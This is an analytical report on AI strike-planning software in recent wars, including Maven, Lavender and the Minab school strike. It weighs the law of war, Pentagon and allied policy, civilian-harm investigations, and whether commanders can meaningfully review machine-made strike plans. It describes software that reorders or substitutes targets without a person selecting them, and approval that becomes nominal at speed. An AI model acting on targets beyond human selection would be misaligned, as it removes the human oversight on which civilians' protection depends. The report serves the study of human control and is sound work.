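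### Lists and ordered plans in these accounts

Nearly all this evidence is about lists or single targets.

| Account | What people had to judge | List or ordered plan | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habsora | Buildings and other structures | List | Moderate: anonymous insiders |
| Lavender | People | List | Moderate on lax checks, weak on the error rate |
| Manson's artillery targeter | Possible targets on a screen | List | One man's experience, in a well-informed book |
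| Iran, first day | More than 1,000 targets, many probably with weapons matched | List with weapons; any linked order is unknown | Strong on the pace, weak on the review |
| Minab | One target from an old database entry | One entry in a list | Fairly strong on the data, weaker on AI |

Two reports on the Iran campaign come closer to describing software that plans a sequence of strikes. Military Times reports that Maven "generates strike packages in near real time". Officers normally use "strike package" for the group of aircraft on a single mission, so the phrase doesn't show that the software linked one mission to the next. The Wall Street Journal's report on late changes of target is better evidence that it did, but the report includes no case in which an officer examined the software's revised missions and found a fault.

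The opening of a war probably follows an ordered plan, whoever writes it, because the first attacks often clear the way for later ones. None of the accounts shows whether any other attack depended on the one in Minab. If one did, an officer with doubts about the school would also have had to revise the rest of the plan, perhaps within hours of the first launch. That extra work would have given staff who dismissed warnings for the sake of speed even more reason to dismiss them.

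## What the law of war and current military rules require people to judge

The officers who approved the attack in Minab had legal duties as well as a procedure to follow, and so does anyone who approves a machine-made plan. The law of war places these duties on people, not programs, so an investigator would look at what the planners, commanders and crews knew and what they did about it. The rules are older than software that can sequence strikes, and applying them to a plan whose parts depend on one another takes some work. Armed forces have added their own rules on human involvement, but most of these concern weapons and may not cover planning software.

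### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest statement of the law. Its Articles 51, 52 and 57 set out most of what a reviewer of strikes must judge.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If attackers doubt whether a school, a house or a place of worship is serving the enemy's forces, they must presume that it isn't. Both conditions concern the present, so an old database entry cannot by itself show that an object meets either one.

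Proportionality limits the civilian harm that an attack on a military objective may cause. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual result doesn't settle whether the attack was lawful. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". Armed forces often set a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths, but an attack within that limit can still be disproportionate. An attack expected to kill two civilians is within a limit of 15, but it is unlawful if the expected military advantage is almost nothing.

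The precautions in Article 57 require people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

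The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law still binds all three countries. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, included all three principles in its 2005 study of customary law. The Pentagon accepts the core of these principles. The DoD Inspector General (2026), whose office audits the department, writes that the law of war requires department personnel to distinguish armed forces from civilians and to take precautions. Customary law leaves more room than the treaty for argument about details, such as how strong the presumption about schools and houses is.

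### Advantage from one strike or from the whole plan

The treaty applies these tests to an "attack", which it defines broadly as an act of violence against the adversary. A strike plan could count as one attack or several, and how it is counted can change the result of the tests.

Many states prefer the broader view. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole, and several other NATO members made similar declarations. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to the "overall" advantage.

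The supply network described earlier supports their argument, because losing B or C alone did not reduce the enemy's supplies but losing both cut them off. A lawyer who judged the strike on B by itself would find no military advantage and so could not accept any civilian deaths. Node D raises the opposite problem. Suppose a plan strikes B, C and D, with these invented figures for civilian deaths.

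| Strike | Expected civilian deaths | Function lost if the plan omits only this strike | What the strike adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 40% | 60 percentage points |
| C | 2 | 40% | 60 percentage points |
| D | 6 | 100% | Nothing |

The whole plan would stop the supplies with ten expected deaths, which a commander might reasonably judge proportionate. But six of those deaths would come from the strike on D, which adds nothing if the strikes on B and C succeed. The duty to minimise harm therefore rules out the strike on D, regardless of the total. If the planners want D as a backup in case the attack on B or C fails, they can wait for the results of those attacks before striking it.

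A reviewer therefore has to weigh the linked strikes together, then assess what each one adds to the rest. Software that records how the strikes depend on one another can supply the figures for both steps. A lawyer who receives only a list of targets paired with weapons can't get those figures from it, and may not know which entries belong together.

It is less clear how large "the whole" can be. If a month-long campaign counted as one attack, planners could justify deaths in the first week by an advantage they hope for in the fourth. The words "concrete and direct" count against this, and they also exclude vague political hopes, such as the hope that a fuel shortage will make a government negotiate. Article 51 also prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. The most workable limit is probably a group of strikes that depend on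 one another, although the treaty doesn't specify this.

### When an earlier strike changes the case for a later one

In the earlier two-step plan, the failure of step 1 cuts step 2's chance of success from 90% to 30%. The expected gain from step 2 then falls from 90 points to 30, while the civilian harm stays at 40 points.

Someone has to judge again whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, because the advantage that justified the attack has shrunk by two thirds. The law does not measure harm or advantage in points, and harm is not excessive merely because it is greater than the advantage.

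A successful strike can also remove the legal justification for a later one. If the first bomb on a bridge brings down both spans, a second attack offers no definite military advantage, and the ruin may no longer be a military objective. Delaying a strike can change the harm expected from it, and removing one strike from a plan can weaken the legal case for the others.

If the software swaps one aircraft for another that carries the same bomb on the same route, the earlier legal judgement probably still holds. A different bomb or a new direction of attack requires a new estimate of the harm. If the software substitutes a target, people need to verify the new target and assess both the expected harm and the military advantage. A useful test is whether the change affects a fact that the earlier judgement relied on. Software can flag such changes only if somebody recorded those facts when the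 commander gave approval.

### Cancelling a sequence that has begun

The duty to cancel or suspend applies when the problem "becomes apparent", but the treaty doesn't specify to whom. If the planning program detects that step 1 has failed but alerts nobody, a commander could claim that nothing had become apparent. The claim would be weak if the headquarters had turned the alerts off, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. It would be stronger if the report was one of thousands and nobody could have known that it mattered.

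Britain's declarations limit the duty to cancel an attack to people who have both the authority and the practical ability to do so. A pilot usually has both until releasing the weapon. Once a missile is in flight, there may be no one with the practical ability to cancel the attack, unless its operators can redirect the missile or make it abort.

The schedule can therefore remove the chance to comply. Suppose step 1 hits at 02:00, a damage report takes 15 minutes, and step 2 uses a missile that flies for 40 minutes. If the plan has the missile arrive at 02:30, its crew must launch it at 01:50, 10 minutes before step 1. If step 1 then fails, the report will come too late to cancel step 2. If the missile instead arrives at 02:55, the crew can wait for the report and launch at 02:15.

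A program designed to finish the plan quickly will choose 02:30 every time, unless someone has entered a rule making step 2 wait for the report. Waiting the 25 minutes may be a real military disadvantage, for instance if the enemy can get a spare radar working in that time, and the law allows for this by requiring only feasible precautions. But the choice between the two schedules is a choice of method, which Article 57 requires people to make with civilians in mind. A commander who sees only a finished timetable may not notice that it contains this choice.

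Letting revised plans go ahead unless somebody objects creates a further difficulty. Article 57 assigns its duties to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. If software substitutes a target and nobody reacts, no person has decided on that attack in the ordinary sense. Responsibility probably falls on whoever set up the arrangement and left it running, but nobody would have verified the target before the attack.

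### Whether software can improve compliance

The legal argument for decision-support software depends on the word "feasible". A staff of ten could not compare every target with current maps, so the law could not require it. If a program can do it in a minute, the check becomes feasible and commanders arguably have to make it. Several targeting experts hope for software checks like this, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. One of their ideas is to compare targets automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. In Minab, such a comparison might well have raised a doubt about the school.

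Software could help even more with the order of strikes. For a small group of targets, a program could estimate the civilian harm from every possible order. Of the four invented plans compared earlier, S was worse than Q on both success and civilian deaths, and Article 57 would hardly permit a commander to choose S knowingly. Without the software, a human staff might never have found Q, and so could not have taken the precaution of choosing it.

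However, the choice between the other three plans depended on the penalty somebody had set for each expected death. Deciding whether the expected deaths are "excessive" requires a judgement about that penalty, so a commander who doesn't know it cannot really claim to have made the judgement, even after approving the plan.

In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC accepted that decision-support software might help people comply with the law by collecting and analysing information faster. It also warned that relying too heavily on the results could lead to worse decisions and violations. Its more recent statements concentrate on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.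 The article explains that a person who activates one may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

A strike plan that changes after approval raises a milder form of this concern. The commander still knows which targets are on the plan but may not know when they will be attacked or under what conditions.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on human control of weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Leaving the term undefined has some logic, because people have less time to think when a ship's gun is defending against missiles than when they are planning an air raid. But a standard that varies with the circumstances is also hard to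 enforce.

It also requires developers to test systems in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must have displays they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive these approvals when there is an urgent military need.

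Michael Horowitz headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the directive came out. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A program can go ahead if it meets the directive's conditions.

Planning software may not have to meet even these conditions, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The term "weapon system" is defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary. A program that produces a timetable for a commander to approve carries no explosive and fires nothing, so its makers can plausibly argue that the directive does not cover it.

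Even if officials treated the software as part of a weapon system, it would probably be exempt from the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may also identify possible targets, prioritise the selected ones and control the "timing of when to fire". A program that took five targets chosen by a commander, put the radar first and sent the bombers in twenty minutes later would still be semi-autonomous, as would one that reordered the attacks during the night.

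The directive therefore treats the choice of target as the decision that needs a person, and order and timing as functions a machine may take over. That division makes sense for a homing missile but fits a strike plan poorly, because the order of strikes can determine how many civilians die and whether a later attack achieves anything. The directive would apply much more strongly if a target moved, the software substituted a new one, and the attack went ahead without a person selecting the new target. The system would then have chosen a target by itself, which meets the directive's definition of autonomy.

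Planning software is still subject to some rules. The law of war applies to every attack. The directive also quotes the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which refer to the department's AI in general. These principles require people to exercise appropriate judgement and care, understand the technology well enough for their role, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they do not require three officials to examine a planning program before officers use it in a war.

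CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by classing the software that fuses data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. The directive's testing rules would then apply to the programs that now shape most decisions. It is hard to decide which software to include, because a scheduler for tanker aircraft also affects when bombs fall, and few people would call it a weapon. The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous systems would also have to change, or it would exclude most planning software even after that software was classed as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

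### The April 2026 doctrine

The Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Almost everything known about the new one comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it.

According to the report in The Straits Times, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop". The earlier quotation about AI that initiates actions while people monitor it comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The doctrine also says that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require the force to adopt completely autonomous systems.

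"Initiates actions" could describe a program that orders a drone to take another photograph or one that launches a missile. The passage is also about the future, so it isn't evidence that any commander already lets software start attacks.

Other passages in the doctrine are more cautious, warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them. The passage most relevant to strike plans makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools they use. These matters go beyond the choice of targets, and Directive 3000.09 allows a machine to handle them. Under the doctrine, a commander who approved each target but accepted the sequence without reading it would still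 be responsible for the sequence.

According to the document, AI may corroborate target information by comparing data from several platforms. This works only if the data are independent, and the database entries that agreed before the Belgrade embassy bombing were not independent.

Officials play down the change. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The spokesperson called the chapter on AI and the stronger emphasis on civilian harm "key updates". A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. What this assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical. Approving a target surely does, but the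 official did not say whether moving a strike from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. does too.

### The update ordered in June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes an instruction to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That instruction protects a commander's right to decide but does not ensure that the commander has enough information or time to decide well.

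*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the memorandum under four headings. One, "Assurance", requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Another, "Accountability", covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. In this summary, accountability therefore concerns the rights of Americans and does not cover mistakes in attacks abroad.

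The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is the latest available to the public. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, a concern that an update would not address if it only added another approval.

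### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can either supervise the weapon live or set limits in advance. Setting limits in advance resembles approving a strike plan with stated conditions. The British phrase is about as flexible as the American one, and both concern weapons.

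British practice is changing, though it is hard to say how far. The defence ministry's documents differ on whether people should take part routinely or only by exception. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in the British plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry could not tell whether a smaller human role had led to more civilian deaths.

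Under NATO's 2021 principles, members are to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. The quoted phrase matches the Pentagon's ethical principles almost word for word. NATO's principles apply to AI applications in general, so they cover decision-support software more clearly than the American directive or the British policy on weapons. But they are broad commitments that each member carries out in its own way, and they don't mention the order of strikes.

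United Nations talks have focused on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

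Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries support early binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The convention under which the talks were held works by consensus, so one objection can block a measure. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states have no say in its decisions.

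Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect strike-planning software, because a person still approves the plans. A state could obey a complete ban and still ask an officer to approve hundreds of software-planned strikes a day without time to read them.

| Rule | What people must do | Whether it covers software that only plans |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Verify targets, weigh and minimise harm, cancel if necessary | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
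| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Probably not |
| US AI ethical principles | Use judgement and care, understand the system, be able to switch it off | Yes, in general terms |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Take responsibility for priorities, effects and timing | Yes, but the text is unpublished |
| British policy, 2022 | Take part in a way that suits the context | Unclear, since it refers to weapons |
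| NATO principles, 2021 | Use judgement and care, and keep human responsibility clear | Yes, in general terms |
| UN instrument | Undecided | Probably not |

### Whether anyone can investigate the errors

All these rules work better if armed forces investigate strikes that go wrong. Proportionality depends on a forecast of civilian harm, and a headquarters cannot know whether its forecasts are accurate unless it compares them with the actual harm.

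The Pentagon set out to improve this work in August 2022 with an action plan on civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. According to the inspector general's May 2026 review, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. It had opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a staff of specialists that federal law requires. A database for recording harm to civilians was due to start operating that October.

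Progress stopped after February 2025, when the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed to abolish the centre or cut it heavily. Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had approved them. The Army stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and staff left or moved to other jobs. The department had fully met none of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The inspector general concluded that the department may be breaking its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have and to follow.

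Poor management had caused delays even before the cuts. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, in the plan's last year. Officials could not rely on the system for tracking progress because its data were incomplete and inaccurate.

Two of the unfinished actions bear on machine-made plans. The first concerned red teams, groups that independently examine a plan and look for alternatives, including from the enemy's point of view. Under the action plan, they were to help prevent the misidentification of targets. A red team is one of the few existing checks that look at a plan as a whole. The Army revived its training course for red teams in 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors. The second action concerned a common vocabulary for levels of certainty across intelligence and operations. The inspector general found that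 the Joint Staff's work on this might not achieve the action plan's goal. If "probable" means 55% to an analyst and 90% to the officer who reads the report, a confidence score can mislead even when it is calculated correctly.

Both of the review's recommendations remain unresolved. The policy chief disagreed that a plan for complying with the law on civilian harm was needed. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but, according to the inspector general, gave no further evidence. Some critics think the review was too mild, and the centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). The Intercept also reports that on the day the review appeared, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The cancelled database could have helped to corroborate such reports.

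Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays reporting by The Intercept, says the number of these staff fell from 40 to nine at the centre during 2025, and from ten to one at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the Iran campaign. It also says the centre's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. The military's separate investigation of that strike shows that it can still examine a case of great public interest, but a wrong strike that attracts no journalists is much less likely to be investigated.

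Some of this work continues. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Nearly all of them died in three air strikes in Yemen, and 18 other incidents were still under investigation, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Human Rights Watch argues that the cuts leave the military less able to investigate unlawful attacks. The Pentagon may restore part of the programme (Rose and Allam, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026).

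Software now does some of the work of the civilian protection staff who were cut. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up that work, and Truthout adds that personnel now use Maven to assess where civilians are. If Maven also supplies the targets, one outdated record could produce both a wrong target and a matching, falsely reassuring description of its surroundings.

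According to the inspector general, the cancelled database was designed to hold standardised reports on incidents of harm. To find out why a sequence of strikes went wrong, investigators would also need each version of the plan, the time of every change, what the screen showed the officer who approved the plan, and whether anyone knew at the time of approval that an earlier strike had failed.

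## Can a commander review a whole plan in the time available

A commander may have minutes to review a sequence of strikes that investigators may later have months to reconstruct. How much anyone can check in that time depends on how many people share the work, how much of it they did earlier, and how closely the steps depend on one another.

### What the numbers allow

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If 1,000 targets each needed one approval, spread evenly over 24 hours, a single approver working without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Ten approvers dividing the list would have about 14 minutes per target, or about seven if they worked 12-hour shifts. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that mentions 2,000 targets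 in 96 hours of the same war. At that rate, a single approver would have just under three minutes per target.

Work done in advance can add far more review time than this. If 20 analysts had worked 40-hour weeks for the three months before the war, they could have spent more than ten hours on each of the 1,000 targets, and an 86-second approval might then be a reasonable final check. But nobody can check in advance what depends on events that day, such as whether the first attack disabled the radar or whether a bridge is still empty.

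A plan of 40 linked steps contains 780 possible pairs of steps. A commander with twenty minutes could spend 30 seconds on each step, but would then have no time to check how the steps depend on each other. Checking every pair instead would leave about a second and a half for each. Most pairs will be unrelated. If software marks the 30 that matter, the commander has 40 seconds for each, but will not see any dependency the software missed among the other 750.

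Adding reviewers helps less with a plan than with a list. If ten officers each review four steps of a 40-step plan, they can spend ten times as long on each step as one officer could, but only 60 of the 780 pairs of steps are assigned to the same officer. Someone still has to review the other 720 pairs, or at least the ones that matter.

Small error rates also add up over a plan. The next table assumes a 40-step plan in which each step has the same chance of being sound and errors occur independently.

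| Chance that each step is sound | Chance of at least one error in the plan |
|---|---|
| 95% | 87% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 4% |

If the software gets each step of a 40-step plan right 99% of the time, the plan has a 33% chance of containing at least one error before review. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, 18% of approved plans will still contain at least one. These figures leave out errors in the dependencies between steps. If the plan also has 30 dependencies, each 99% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error before review rises to about 50%.

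The weakest of these assumptions is that errors are independent. Suppose the 40 steps depend on four old database files, ten steps per file, and each file has a 1% chance of being wrong. Only about 4% of plans will contain an error, but each of those will have at least ten faulty steps. A reviewer with twenty minutes would do much better to check the four files than to look at all 40 steps. An "error" here could be anything from a poor fuse setting to a school listed as a naval building, so the percentages don't show how much harm would follow.

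### Whether fast approval is only nominal

Critics of fast approval argue that a person with 86 seconds can read what the screen displays but can't check whether it is right. If the display is wrong, the approver will be wrong too, and the approval will record who approved the decision without improving it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) observes that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about targets and force, and into assessments of likely civilian harm. If one system supplies all three, the approver has no outside source to check them against.

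At a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reports. The official page for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Two of them work for organisations that campaign on the subject, which doesn't make them wrong. But the documents submitted for the record include the +972 investigation of Lavender, so the hearing partly repeated evidence that was already public, and the warning should count as informed opinion.

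The software may also replace people who used to check one another. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A conventional planning team has many specialists, and their disagreements work as checks and balances. Clark says that an AI system may consider the same factors, but that it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision. His claim is too strong for optimisation programs, but it fairly describes many systems that learn from data.

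The reply to the critics is that people can still exercise judgment when they decide quickly. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, was escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions at the edge of a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the firing positions would have complied with the law and the rules of engagement. He and his wingman held back because the bombs would have destroyed nearby buildings and the enemy fire seemed to be doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the positions 15 minutes later.

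But Cantwell could see the convoy for himself, and he had one decision to make. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that when people ask for a human in the loop, they imagine Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch because he believed, correctly, that the warning was false. Petrov also had one decision to make. An officer looking at the six-hundredth target of the day, with only the software's account of it, is in a much worse position than either of them. Approval very probably becomes nominal when speed is combined with volume and a single source of information, though speed alone does not make it so.

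### Moving judgement earlier

Commanders could instead make most of their judgments before the plan exists, by setting the objectives, the areas and kinds of target to leave alone, and the harm they will accept. The software would then plan within those limits. This raises the question of which missions need approval in real time and which can lawfully be conducted through "autonomy bounded in advance by human command" (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Commanders already work this way when they issue rules of engagement. Limits set when there is time to think may also be wiser than limits improvised under pressure, and they apply equally to every strike.

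But a limit works only if the data are right. A rule against attacking schools would not have protected the school in Minab, because the database listed the building as a military facility. Limits written for single strikes can also permit a plan that no commander would accept as a whole. A ceiling of two expected civilian deaths per strike allows up to 80 expected deaths in a plan of 40 strikes. A second ceiling for the whole plan would prevent this, but only if someone foresaw the need for it.

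Automated air defences are the usual precedent. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that they engage targets by themselves only within narrow limits that people set in advance. A campaign plan may include bridges, radars, headquarters and power stations, so the people setting its limits would have to anticipate far more than they do for an air-defence battery, which has one kind of task.

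### Using software to free time

A more hopeful argument is that planning software could give reviewers the time they now lack. Headquarters staff spend many hours collecting data and preparing briefings. According to the commentary in War on the Rocks, if software did that work, the officer's job would shift from producing the analysis to questioning it.

The gain could be large even without more staff. One approver with 1,000 targets and 24 hours could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 routine ones, which takes seven and a half hours, and nearly ten minutes on each of the 100 hard ones. This depends on sorting the targets correctly. In Minab, the file described a naval building on a known base, so a program relying on that file might well have classed it as routine.

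A headquarters may also use the time it saves for something else, such as handling more targets, shortening the cycle or reducing staff. War on the Rocks favours smaller staffs, which are easier to disperse and hide, although it wants to keep the experienced officers who can challenge a plan. It accepts that reviewing a polished recommendation is a different task from building one, and that better software may hide a weak assumption behind more persuasive reasoning. An enemy could exploit this with decoy formations and false signals, without tampering with the software. Officers who no longer plan by hand may also lose the skill they need to question a plan, or to make one when the network fails.

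The commentary proposes testing a redesigned staff in one headquarters first. That seems right, because calculation can't show whether a headquarters would spend the freed time on review. The test would need to record how the staff spent their hours as well as how fast they produced plans.

### The cost of going slowly

Slower review can also lead to deaths, including civilian deaths if it prolongs a war. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea from the American colonel John Boyd. In war, whoever gets through the loop faster has an advantage. According to Small Wars Journal, limits that only make American forces slower and more vulnerable may increase the harm they were meant to reduce, especially if adversaries ignore those limits.

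David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, says that a four-star general had to approve every bomb there and that restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He also says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At 10,000 a day, a headquarters would need 100 approvers on duty around the clock to give each target 14 minutes.

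These cases are weaker evidence against review than they first seem. Deptula attributes the 45 days to restrictions that required, for some targets, complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Faster software would not have changed that requirement. Nobody can know what killing Mullah Omar would have changed. Deptula also expects the important targets in a war with China to be far from civilians. But an unnamed Pentagon official quoted in the same article warned that using speed to one's advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians", and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

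How much a delay matters depends on the target. A bridge will still be there in an hour. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. In the same answer, reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he said policy must account for different levels of risk. Review delays an attack only if everything else is ready. If crews need three hours to arm and fuel the aircraft, a twenty-minute review that starts at the same time adds no delay, though a change it leads to might.

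Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser at the Pentagon, told Lyngaas that the issue is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", or whether one can risk not doing so. A commander may have to act quickly against a missile in its first 90 seconds, but can usually choose to take more time over most of the targets in a bank prepared months ahead.

### Which judgements to keep human

Summers accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and concludes that they should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. Summers argues that allied governments should agree now, before the systems are fully in place, which judgements people will continue to make. In Summers's view, the technology that speeds up targeting should also improve the quality of oversight.

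The argument relies on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully make a strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can split a coalition, anger a country whose support will be needed for a peace settlement, or lead local people to stop supplying the attacker with intelligence. There is no fixed rule for deciding such matters. Cantwell faced a small version of the problem over the Afghan town, where he could lawfully have bombed but chose not to.

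Whether a plan's political cost is acceptable is a good candidate for a judgement that people should keep, and it is better made about a whole plan than about a list of separate strikes. Forty strikes might each be acceptable, but carrying them all out in one night might draw a neighbouring country into the war. A commander can consider that risk without checking every fuse. But nobody can judge the political cost without knowing, for example, that one of the strikes is next to a mosque, so the commander needs staff or software to point out details like that and leave out technical ones like the fuses.

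Summers's starting point may be too pessimistic for planned targets, where months of preparation can leave plenty of time to meet the present standard of review. It is more convincing for emerging targets and for revisions made during an operation. The claim that good oversight brings strategic advantage is plausible but hard to test, because a coalition that holds together with good oversight might have done so without it.

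### Designs for review

A headquarters can use its review time better in several ways, and can combine them. There is no public evidence from trials of any of these methods on whole strike plans.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Hasty acceptance of harm a commander would normally refuse | Rules out some sound attacks | Long use in rules of engagement; depends on correct data |
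| Independent check of identity | Wrong or outdated targets | Staff time for every target | Strong for the need (Belgrade, Minab), weaker for the remedy |
| Approval in stages | Later steps that rely on an earlier failure | Waiting, and missed opportunities | Calculation only |
| Re-approval after replanning | Approvals that no longer fit the facts | Interruptions during the operation | Calculation only |
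| Display of dependencies and rejected alternatives | Faults in the connections, hidden trade-offs | Reading time, and possible overtrust | Moderate, from experiments on simple tasks |
| Slower handling of high-risk steps | Attention spread too thinly | Delay, and the risk of poor sorting | Weak |
| Authority to stop | Problems that appear after approval | Wasted effort, danger to crews in mid-mission | A few cases |
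| Audit records | Mistakes that recur because nobody traces them | Storage, secrecy, staff to read them | Indirect |

Members of Congress have proposed versions of several of these. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would make commanders independently verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would also legally require commanders and operators to retain appropriate levels of human judgement over lethal force, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

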